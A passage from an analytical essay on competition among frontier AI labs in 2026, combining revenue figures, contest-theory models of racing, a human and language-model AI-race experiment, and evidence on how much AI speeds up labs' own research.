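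Google thus gains in some ways when Anthropic does well, which gives it a reason not to ruin Anthropic. But Google still competes with Anthropic. It launched a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on the day it reported its third-quarter results, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026).

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn

Several labs had large revenues in the third quarter of 2026. The table combines figures from Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and, for Google's parent company Alphabet, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

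| Company | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | about 10 | −10.9 |
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 40.6 |

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are not directly comparable because the companies count revenue differently. If a customer buys $100 of AI services through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion on its own method and $70 billion on Anthropic's. If the same ratio held for the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would be about $14 billion on Anthropic's method, which would close more than half of the gap.

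Anthropic earns most of its revenue from large businesses that pay for what they use. Customers who spend at least $100,000 a year brought in 74 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over nine months, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) notes that the company has no plan to sell advertising. Few consumers use Claude. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use it in 2026, against 36.6 percent for ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Gemini.

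Alphabet still gets most of its revenue from advertising, which brought in $82.0 billion of the quarter's $127.6 billion. Google Cloud brought in $30.7 billion, double what it did a year earlier, and made an operating profit of $11.1 billion. These figures combine what Google earns from its AI models with what it earns by renting out computers.

OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, only 8.5 percent of its weekly users. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in August that business customers were bringing in more revenue than consumers, according to 网通社's *OpenAI企业业务收入超预期 成为主要收入来源* (2026), a Chinese news post. The company had expected consumers to bring in 60 percent of revenue at the start of the year, and business customers to catch up only by the end of it. Advertising in ChatGPT is small but growing. It reached an annualized $3 billion on Cyber Monday, a single busy shopping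 day, up from $2 billion less than a month earlier, according to Gupta's *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*.

Anthropic's home market is big businesses, OpenAI's is the general public, and Google's is advertising, but the three increasingly compete for business customers. OpenAI now depends mostly on them, as Anthropic does, and TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) links Google Cloud's growth partly to AI for businesses. This is a move from the bottom row of the table above towards the top.

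Customers also respond quickly to new models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then were flat through November, largely because GPT-6.2 disappointed users. OpenAI had also mistakenly undercharged many subscribers at GPT-6.2's launch, so weak demand may not be the whole reason. Some of Anthropic's figures suggest more loyalty. Its existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, and more than half of its large customers now use both its developer platform and its own applications, up from about 30 percent at the end of 2025. But these customers may also be spending more with its rivals.

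The revenue figures show that one company's growth doesn't require the others to shrink, at least while the whole market grows this fast. They provide much less evidence about profit. Alphabet is the only one of the three with a large operating profit, and most of its revenue comes from advertising, which it dominated before chatbots existed.

### One general model for every niche

A model that writes software can also draft a contract or summarise a medical record, whereas a magnetic flowmeter can't measure oil. Anthropic's customers, for example, use Claude for coding, research and analysis. When a lab improves its general model for one niche, it also improves its product in the others, so its rivals have to respond in all of them.

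Suppose that each of the three labs has a home niche worth 30 and sells one general model in all three. Customers in a lab's home niche prefer its model, and so a rival's effort counts with them for only a fraction θ of the home lab's effort. If each lab chooses a single level of effort for its general model, Tullock's formula at r = 1 gives

x = 60θ(2 + θ)/(1 + 2θ)²

| θ | Chance that a lab keeps its home niche | Spending per lab |
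|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 18.8 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 15 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 8.8 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

A home advantage of two to one hardly reduces spending. Even when customers count a rival's effort at only a quarter of its value, each lab spends 15, as much as when two labs competed in every niche. A lab's effort now helps it in three niches at once, which offsets much of the protection that the niches provide. Models surely do have different strengths, as Amodei observes, but the differences would have to be very large to make the race much less intense.

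Anthropic's prospectus also suggests that the company doesn't feel secure in its market position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the core business plan as recursive self-improvement and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, so the warning may overstate what its managers believe. Still, it counts against the view that a lab can do well simply by being different from its rivals.

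Labs can specialise their models. OpenAI is preparing models for markets such as cybersecurity, and sells a version of ChatGPT for investment banks. These products may make it harder for customers to switch to another lab, especially if they are closely integrated with a bank's own records. But if labs build them on their general models, a lab that falls behind in general capability will eventually have worse specialised products too.

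### Niche profits pay for the race

Even a perfectly safe niche may speed up the race, because its profits can buy computing power for research. Tullock's formula leaves this out because it assumes that every lab can find the money it wants to spend.

Suppose three labs would each like to spend 20 on the race but can raise only 10, so each spends 10. If each then earns 5 in a safe niche, each spends 15. All niche profit goes into the race until each lab is spending 20, and only profit beyond that stays out. If only one lab has a highly profitable niche and the other two can still spend only 10, that lab does best by spending 22.4, and its chance of winning rises from a third to 53 percent.

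Google may be that lab. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, according to ABC Color, far more than Google Cloud's revenue. Advertising covered much of the difference, but the company's free cash flow was still negative $9.1 billion. Part of the capital spending buys computers for cloud customers, so Google's advertising helps pay for the data centres that Anthropic rents.

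OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the same link in a memo to staff. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026) quotes him as writing that revenue "helps pay for the research and compute" needed to make AI capabilities cheaper and more widely available. Investors also pay for much of this, since OpenAI's operating loss exceeds its revenue. But Amodei told Patel that a lab without revenue couldn't raise money, so niche profits probably add to a lab's funds and also help it attract outside capital.

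In the short run, a popular product can slow a lab's research. Labs buy their computing power in advance, and Amodei pointed out that unexpectedly high customer demand then leaves less of it for research. In his illustration, a lab spends $100 billion on computing power, splits it equally between customers and research, and earns $150 billion in revenue, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers instead use $60 billion worth, research falls to $40 billion, revenue rises to $180 billion and profit rises to $80 billion. The lab does $10 billion less research this year but has $30 billion more to spend on research next year, if it can find the chips.

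## The view that a concentrated prize can reduce effort

The calculations so far mostly assumed that each extra unit of research costs a lab as much as the last, and that the labs are equally strong. Contest theorists have dropped both assumptions, and in some of their models a more concentrated prize or a more decisive contest reduces contestants' effort.

### Dividing a fixed sum of prize money

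In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) asked how the organiser of a contest should divide a fixed sum to get the most effort. The highest effort wins the first prize, the second-highest wins the second, and so on. Each contestant knows its own ability, which determines how hard effort is for it, but not its rivals' abilities. If each extra unit of effort is as hard as the last (linear costs) or easier (concave costs), the whole sum should go to the winner. If each extra unit is harder (convex costs), several prizes may do better.

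Moldovanu and Sela assume in their model that contestants care only about their average winnings and that no contestant looks stronger than another at the start. The second assumption fits frontier labs badly because they know a good deal about each other.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) reaches a stronger conclusion from different assumptions. When contestants are identical and have convex costs, more unequal prizes always lower effort. In a talk on an earlier version, Strack (2017) described the setting as an all-pay contest with complete information, meaning that the highest effort always wins and everyone knows everyone's costs.

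An example shows where the effect comes from. Three identical labs compete for prizes totaling 90, and an effort of x costs x²/30. Each unit of effort therefore costs more than the last, with the tenth costing about 0.6 and the thirtieth about 2. Let q be the chance that a lab's effort beats a given rival's. With a single prize, the lab wins 90q² on average, because it must beat both rivals. With prizes of 60 for first place and 30 for second, it wins 60q² + 30 × 2q(1 − q) on average, which simplifies to 60q. In equilibrium, the cost of each effort equals these average winnings minus the third prize, which a lab gets even if it does nothing. Solving for effort and averaging over q gives the figures in the table.

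| First, second and third prize | Average effort, linear costs | Average effort, convex costs |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 0, 0 | 30 | 26.0 |
| 60, 30, 0 | 30 | 28.3 |
| 45, 45, 0 | 30 | 28.9 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 20 | 23.1 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, each lab spends 30 on average, whatever the shape of its cost curve. Convex costs change how much work that money buys. When only first place pays, a middling effort rarely wins anything, so the labs' efforts spread out between very low and very high, and with convex costs the very high efforts are expensive for the work they add.

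The last two rows matter more for the argument about AI. Moving money from the winner to the runner-up raises effort, but moving it to the last-place lab lowers effort, because that lab then gets paid even if it does nothing. A decisive capability takes money from both the runner-up and the last-place lab. If it replaces three guaranteed niches worth 30 each with a single prize of 90, average effort rises from 0 to 26, even with convex costs. If the last-place lab was already earning nothing and the capability takes only the runner-up's 30, average effort falls from 28.3 to 26. The result therefore supports predicting a calmer race only if the last-place lab had little to lose.

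Fang and colleagues also find that effort falls when more contestants join or the whole competition grows in scale. For example, three American labs might compete at home for a prize of 90 while three Chinese labs do the same. If the two markets merge and all six labs compete for both prizes, average effort in this example falls from 26.0 to 24.1.

### Are a lab's costs convex?

A lab short of chips and researchers probably does have convex costs. It uses the chips it has on contract first, then rents more at a premium, then outbids rivals for whatever is left. It hires the researchers who want to join before it pays enormous sums to recruit those who don't. It also runs its most promising experiments first.

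Automated research could have the opposite effect. If a lab's AI systems make further research easier, its costs are concave over some range, and Moldovanu and Sela's result then favours a single prize. People who expect recursive self-improvement therefore have a reason to doubt that convex costs will slow labs down, at least until labs run out of chips. A lab's costs might well be concave at first and convex later. *Choosing your own luck* notes that in such mixed cases the result depends on the exact shape of the costs, and that the best division may be neither a single prize nor the opposite extreme.

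The same work points out that the results of Fang and colleagues are for contests without noise, or luck. Adding luck can reverse them. Suppose the same three labs face the same convex costs, but Tullock's formula at r = 1 sets their chances of winning, and the two labs that miss the first prize compete for the second with the efforts they have already made. A single prize of 90 then draws an effort of 17.3 from each lab, while two prizes of 45 draw 13.7. A middling effort has a fair chance of winning, so a lab no longer has to gamble on a very high one. The claim that concentration reduces effort therefore needs convex costs and a contest in which luck plays little part.

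### The discouragement effect

Inequality between labs is a more general reason to expect less effort. In an all-pay auction between two labs that each value the prize at 100, each lab picks its effort at random between 0 and 100 and spends 50 on average.

If the second lab now values the prize at only 60, it will never spend more than 60, so the first lab has no reason to go above 60 either. The first lab picks an effort at random between 0 and 60, which averages 30. The second stays out 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks from the same range, so it averages 18. Together they spend 48 on average, less than half of the earlier 100.

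Neither lab can improve on this. If the second lab spends x, it wins with probability x/60, so it breaks even on average. If the first spends x, it wins with probability 0.4 + x/100, so its expected profit is 40 at any spending level up to 60.

Economists call this fall in effort the *discouragement effect*. The weaker lab gives up some of the time, so the stronger one can win with less effort. This can happen even if both labs value the prize equally. If the weaker lab values it at 100 but has to pay 1.67 for work that its rival gets for 1, it does exactly as much work as in the example.

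When one lab is stronger, decisiveness affects how much the labs spend in a way that doesn't show up when they are equal. The table compares Tullock's formula at r = 1 with the all-pay auction, where r is infinite. The stronger lab always values the prize at 100.

| Value to the weaker lab | Total effort at r = 1 | Total effort in an all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 37.5 | 48 |
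| 40 | 28.6 | 28 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 12 |

When the labs are equally matched, the more decisive contest draws twice the effort. Once the weaker lab's value falls below about 41, the more decisive contest draws less effort, because luck was the main thing keeping that lab in the race. A larger prize still raises effort in every row, and doubling both labs' values doubles the total. The discouragement effect is therefore a good objection to the claim that decisiveness always speeds up a race, but it is a poor objection to the claim that a bigger prize does.

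### Races with several steps

Labs compete over more than one round. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which two firms advance towards a finishing line, and effort makes progress more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are level.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 90, which goes to the first to make two breakthroughs. Each breakthrough is a separate contest at r = 1, meaning a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If each lab has one breakthrough, the next decides the race, and each spends 22.5. If one lab leads by one to nil, winning the next contest gives it 90, while losing returns it to a tied race worth 22.5, so it has 67.5 at stake. The follower has only 22.5 at stake, because winning would just tie the race. The leader spends 12.7 and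 the follower 4.2, a total of 16.9, compared with 45 in the deciding contest.

Each competitor spends 14.8 before either has made a breakthrough, and the follower cuts its spending by more than two thirds after the first breakthrough. On this account, an intense race can suddenly slow down. If automated research gives a lab an early lead that is hard to reverse, the race slows sooner. This is somewhat reassuring about the later stages of a race, but not about the period before anyone is ahead.

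### Who enters the race

A concentrated prize may keep weak labs from entering the race. Economists have also modelled the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, as an all-pay contest in which teams must invest in research. In their model, only the most competitive teams take part if the winner takes everything. Because artificial general intelligence is hard to build, they expect the number of competing teams to stay small.

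The earlier example shows why if we add a third lab that values the prize at 50. If it spends 50, it beats the first lab five times in six and the second nine times in ten, so it beats both 75 percent of the time. Its expected winnings are 37.5, so it loses 12.5 on average. Every other positive effort also loses money on average, so the third lab stays out.

A second prize can give the third lab a reason to compete. Suppose the runner-up gets 20. If its rivals carried on as before, the third lab could spend almost nothing and still collect the 20 whenever the second lab stayed out, which is 40 percent of the time. In the model of general AI, an intermediate prize for partial progress raises the chance that someone finds the dominant system. Revenue from today's coding tools and chatbots looks a lot like such a prize. If so, profitable niches keep labs in the race that would have left a winner-take-all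 contest, which is a reason to doubt that niches make the race calmer.

Software contests offer some field evidence on how contestants of different strength respond to competition. *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues, 2013) studied algorithm contests that assigned contestants at random. In a later version of the study, with 2,775 contestants in 755 contests, most people did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. Frontier labs presumably resemble the most skilled. However, the contests varied the number of rivals, so they are weaker evidence on the effect of a more concentrated prize.

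### People in an AI race game

None of these models includes safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

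At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Players in this game have an incentive to choose Unsafe. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 each. If one of them switches to Unsafe once, that player wins outright and, even with the maximum risk at 90 percent, faces only a 10 percent risk, for an expected payoff of about 99. If both always choose Unsafe at that maximum, they tie again and each expects about 7.

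The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Excluding the first round, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted less Unsafe play at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They had also predicted that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would affect their choices, but they found no effect. They added the 10 percent group after seeing how people behaved in the first wave.

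The findings about falling behind therefore come from exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, depending on the regression.

The evidence for an effect of position is much weaker. In the fullest regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the player's first move, the estimate is smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened before it.

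To interpret the pattern, they modeled a population in which strategies that earn more points spread. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe does best. At 60 percent, the most successful strategy starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent, and at 90 percent it starts with Safe and then copies the opponent.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, at 17 percent, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often, at 83 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came close to that average, at 54 percent, but the behaviour of individual models varied much less than that of people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly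 every round when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high.

The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Part of the reversal may be an artefact, since Unsafe moves put a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano, without any such description, chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in every position.

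It is also doubtful that such models follow the game. When the researchers tested a smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. The findings are very weak evidence about how companies behave.

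### Does falling behind discourage or provoke?

The theory predicts that a lab in second place will put in less effort, and the experiment suggests that it will take more risks. Both can be true because effort and risk are separate choices. If a lab trails its rival by 5 units and both are sure to gain 10, the trailing lab will lose. If it switches to a plan that yields either 0 or 20 with equal chances, its average progress stays the same but it wins half the time. The leader has no reason to take such a gamble. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of choice, in which contestants change how spread out their results are without changing the average.

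Skipping safety tests can be a gamble of this sort, and it also saves money. A trailing lab could therefore cut both its research budget and its safety work. Total spending on the race would fall while the chance of an accident rose.

The experiment could not have detected discouragement, because players had no way to drop out, and extra speed required no up-front payment and earned more in every round. Someone who was sure to lose also faced no setback, so Unsafe was the better choice for them. These payoffs may therefore explain some of the extra risk-taking by people who were behind, if it is real. A failing company whose owners have already lost their investment is in a similar position, but a lab with a profitable niche still has something to protect.

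The experiment also can't show whether concentrating the prize makes people less careful, because the winner always got the whole prize of 100. The players were strangers who spent about twenty minutes on the task for at most £7, and they risked only their own earnings. A lab has a board, investors and customers who might punish recklessness, which should make it more careful than the players. But much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on other people, which would tend to make the lab less careful.

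The finding most likely to carry over to AI labs is that players copied their rivals, since people do the same in many repeated games of cooperation. But each player in the experiment saw the opponent's last choice. Labs see when a rival releases a model but rarely see how much safety testing it skipped, so they would be reacting partly to guesses.

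## Whether leading in AI research decides everything else

Early in 2026, Anthropic was winning over developers and businesses with Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and Cowork, a similar tool for office work. OpenAI and Google both changed course in response, which is some evidence that labs believe leading in coding will decide who wins the other markets. Whether they are right depends on how much AI speeds up research and how long a lead lasts.

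### The turn to coding

In March 2026, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that she called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call" and wanted the company to focus on coding and business customers. A week later, OpenAI closed Sora, its six-month-old video app, and pulled back from handling purchases inside ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*.

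Axios gives ordinary business reasons for closing Sora. It used a lot of scarce computing power, made no profit, and exposed OpenAI to copyright and safety complaints ahead of a possible stock market listing. Any lab that cared about profit might have dropped it. If a dollar of computing power earns 80 cents from video and $1.20 from coding, a lab has reason to move its chips to coding even if it doesn't expect coding to lead to self-improving AI. Closing a profitable product to make room for coding would have been much stronger evidence that OpenAI considers coding decisive.

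Sales alone don't explain how OpenAI uses its own models. In its July announcement of GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The starting share may have been tiny, but nobody outside the lab pays for this use. OpenAI also aims to build a model by March 2028 that can do AI research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

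In April 2026, Google DeepMind formed a team to improve Gemini at long programming tasks, partly because its researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* quotes a memo by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin: "To win the final sprint, we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution." Brin told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that improves itself. Mint describes the project's aim as "AI takeoff".

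The Decoder also reports that Google increasingly relies on models that are trained on its internal code and can't be released. These models bring in no revenue directly, so Google must want them for what they do inside the company. But they may speed up the engineers who maintain search as much as the ones who build Gemini. Google ranks some teams by how much they use its internal coding tool, and Meta tracks how much AI its staff use.

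A lab can use the same coding model to earn revenue and to pursue self-improvement, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Whether coding decides the other markets affects how hard labs race, because if it does, a lab's existing business is also at stake.

Neither company has put all its resources into coding. After closing Sora, OpenAI kept testing advertisements in ChatGPT and developing a hardware device. A DeepMind employee told Axios, in *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), that Google hadn't prioritised coding agents while it raced to defend search from ChatGPT. Google therefore protected its most profitable niche first and turned to coding once it had fallen behind there, which fits the view that niches soften the rivalry.

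### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and headcount. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

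The main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If both central estimates are right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

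The result depends on METR's choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4, METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison.

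Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's own estimates have been a little lower. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's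 early-warning threshold. The public wording was defensible in August, but it is poor evidence that AI had not doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

Employees report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and because people find it hard to judge such things accurately.

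Even if AI really does make some tasks 12 times as fast, the lab as a whole could be working only twice as fast. If AI speeds up 55 percent of the work by that much and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. The rest might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR saw only early signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

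*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15 percent of the published technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, and the agents worked without human colleagues. The result is evidence against the idea that labs could already do without their researchers, but not against METR's estimate, which concerns researchers and AI working together.

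### Google's assessment of itself

Google DeepMind assessed its own research in its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. It saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and rated the risk of such acceleration as low for now, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026).

It relied mainly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI writes more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but people still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong. The share of code changes that staff hand over entirely to agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. These shares don't measure how much faster the work goes, because a lab could hand its easiest tasks to AI and still wait just as long for the hard ones.

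DeepMind also keeps its own index, built from 92 tests. After 1 April 2026, Gemini's score rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before, which is 30 percent faster. The difference isn't statistically significant, but about half a year of data after April was too little to distinguish a modest acceleration from chance. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more money and computing power.

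Google's leaders have given a different impression. When Argon came out, Brin said the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement. On 30 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited advances in self-improvement for Google's faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Google released more models between the safety report and Kavukcuoglu's statement, so research may have sped up in that time. But the safety report contains measurements, and executives have reason to impress investors who worry about the cost of AI. A developer also has reason to call its own risks low.

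### When a speed-up sustains itself

A doubled pace does not mean a lead will keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a lab stopped adding people and chips, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Cunningham and his coauthor Parker Whitfill work at METR, so the paper's calibration is not fully independent of METR's assessment.

They trace what happens when a lab raises its algorithmic efficiency by 1 percent, meaning it can train its models with 1 percent less computing power. This adds about 0.065 points to the models' score on the Epoch index. They estimate that each point makes research about 9 percent more productive, so 0.065 points add about 0.6 percent. They assume that 0.6 percent more research eventually yields 0.6 percent more efficiency, because research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.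 A 1 percent gain in efficiency therefore leads to a further gain of 0.6 percent. For the further gain to be a full 1 percent, each index point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

The strength of the loop is the fraction that comes back. The next table shows what this strength implies for two labs that run the same loop, one with 10 percent more people and chips for research. The last column gives the pace of progress once it has settled, compared with a lab whose AI doesn't help with research.

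| Strength of the loop | Better-resourced lab's eventual lead in efficiency | Settled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 2 |
| 0.6 | 27% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 159% | 10 |
| 1 or more | grows without limit | keeps rising |

At a strength of 0.6, the loop nearly triples the advantage that money buys, but then the gap stops growing. A strength of 0.5 is enough to double a lab's pace, so METR's finding at Anthropic is compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. It is also compatible with a stronger loop, because the pace takes time to settle, and a lab that has doubled its speed after one year may still be accelerating.

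Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of 0.6 is fragile. It assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year, a figure that covers only the first stage of training. They also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process, which raises the strength of the loop to about 1.2 with the same growth in research effort. If labs' research effort has instead grown fivefold a year, which is possible now that they run so many coding agents, the strength falls to 0.4. The researchers think the loop has been getting stronger, and they list data that labs could publish to settle the matter, starting with their spending on staff, experiments and running AI for research.

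A loop stronger than 1 might also last only a short time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose training has two steps that each cost $50 million. If AI cuts the cost of the first step from $50 million to $5 million, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Even if the first step became free, the total would still be $50 million.

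Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Progress could accelerate in the narrow ones alone, perhaps because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but not whether a legal strategy was wise. The lab with the best automated researchers would then pull ahead in coding and mathematics without gaining much on a rival that serves hospitals. They acknowledge that such progress could spill over to broad capabilities later.

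### How long a lead has lasted

Google has recently both led and trailed its rivals. According to FutureSearch, Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, each ranked first at launch on the index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the latter by four points. By the summer of 2026, Google's best models were about 15 points behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) reports that Google delayed its next flagship by two months because it still trailed in areas such as coding, and then replaced DeepMind's chief. By late November, new Gemini models had narrowed the gap again.

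This is hard to reconcile with a lead that compounds quickly. Google was ahead in November 2025, when its engineers were supposedly starting to benefit from AI, and it lost that lead within months. It was then behind in the capability that is meant to decide the race, and it recovered some ground within months too. If METR's figure for Anthropic (1.9 times the old pace) and DeepMind's for Google (1.3 times) measured the same thing, and both labs had previously moved at the same speed, Anthropic would gain three and a half months of progress at the old pace on Google every half year. Public benchmarks show no such steadily widening gap. However, Google is an unusually rich follower, and a smaller lab might not have recovered.

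Public rankings can also mislead, because they compare only the models that labs have chosen to release. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three more models between July and October and had released none of them by the time of its report. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when these internal models are counted, because the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos. METR also explains that its estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. Google may be holding models back as well. When Brin recorded his remarks about Argon, he said the company would be a couple of models further on by the time the video appeared.

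The loop depends on a lab's internal model, which does the research, while customers can only buy the public one. A lab might therefore fall to third place on a public leaderboard and still have the best automated researcher. It might also top the leaderboard only because it releases its models sooner. The rise and fall of Google's public rank is good evidence that leads in the competition for customers are brief, but weaker evidence about leads in research.

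### How leads leak

A lead shrinks when rivals learn what the leader knows. One way they learn is by distilling the leader's models, but they can't distil a model that the leader keeps to itself. The longer labs use their best models only internally, the less distillation helps followers.

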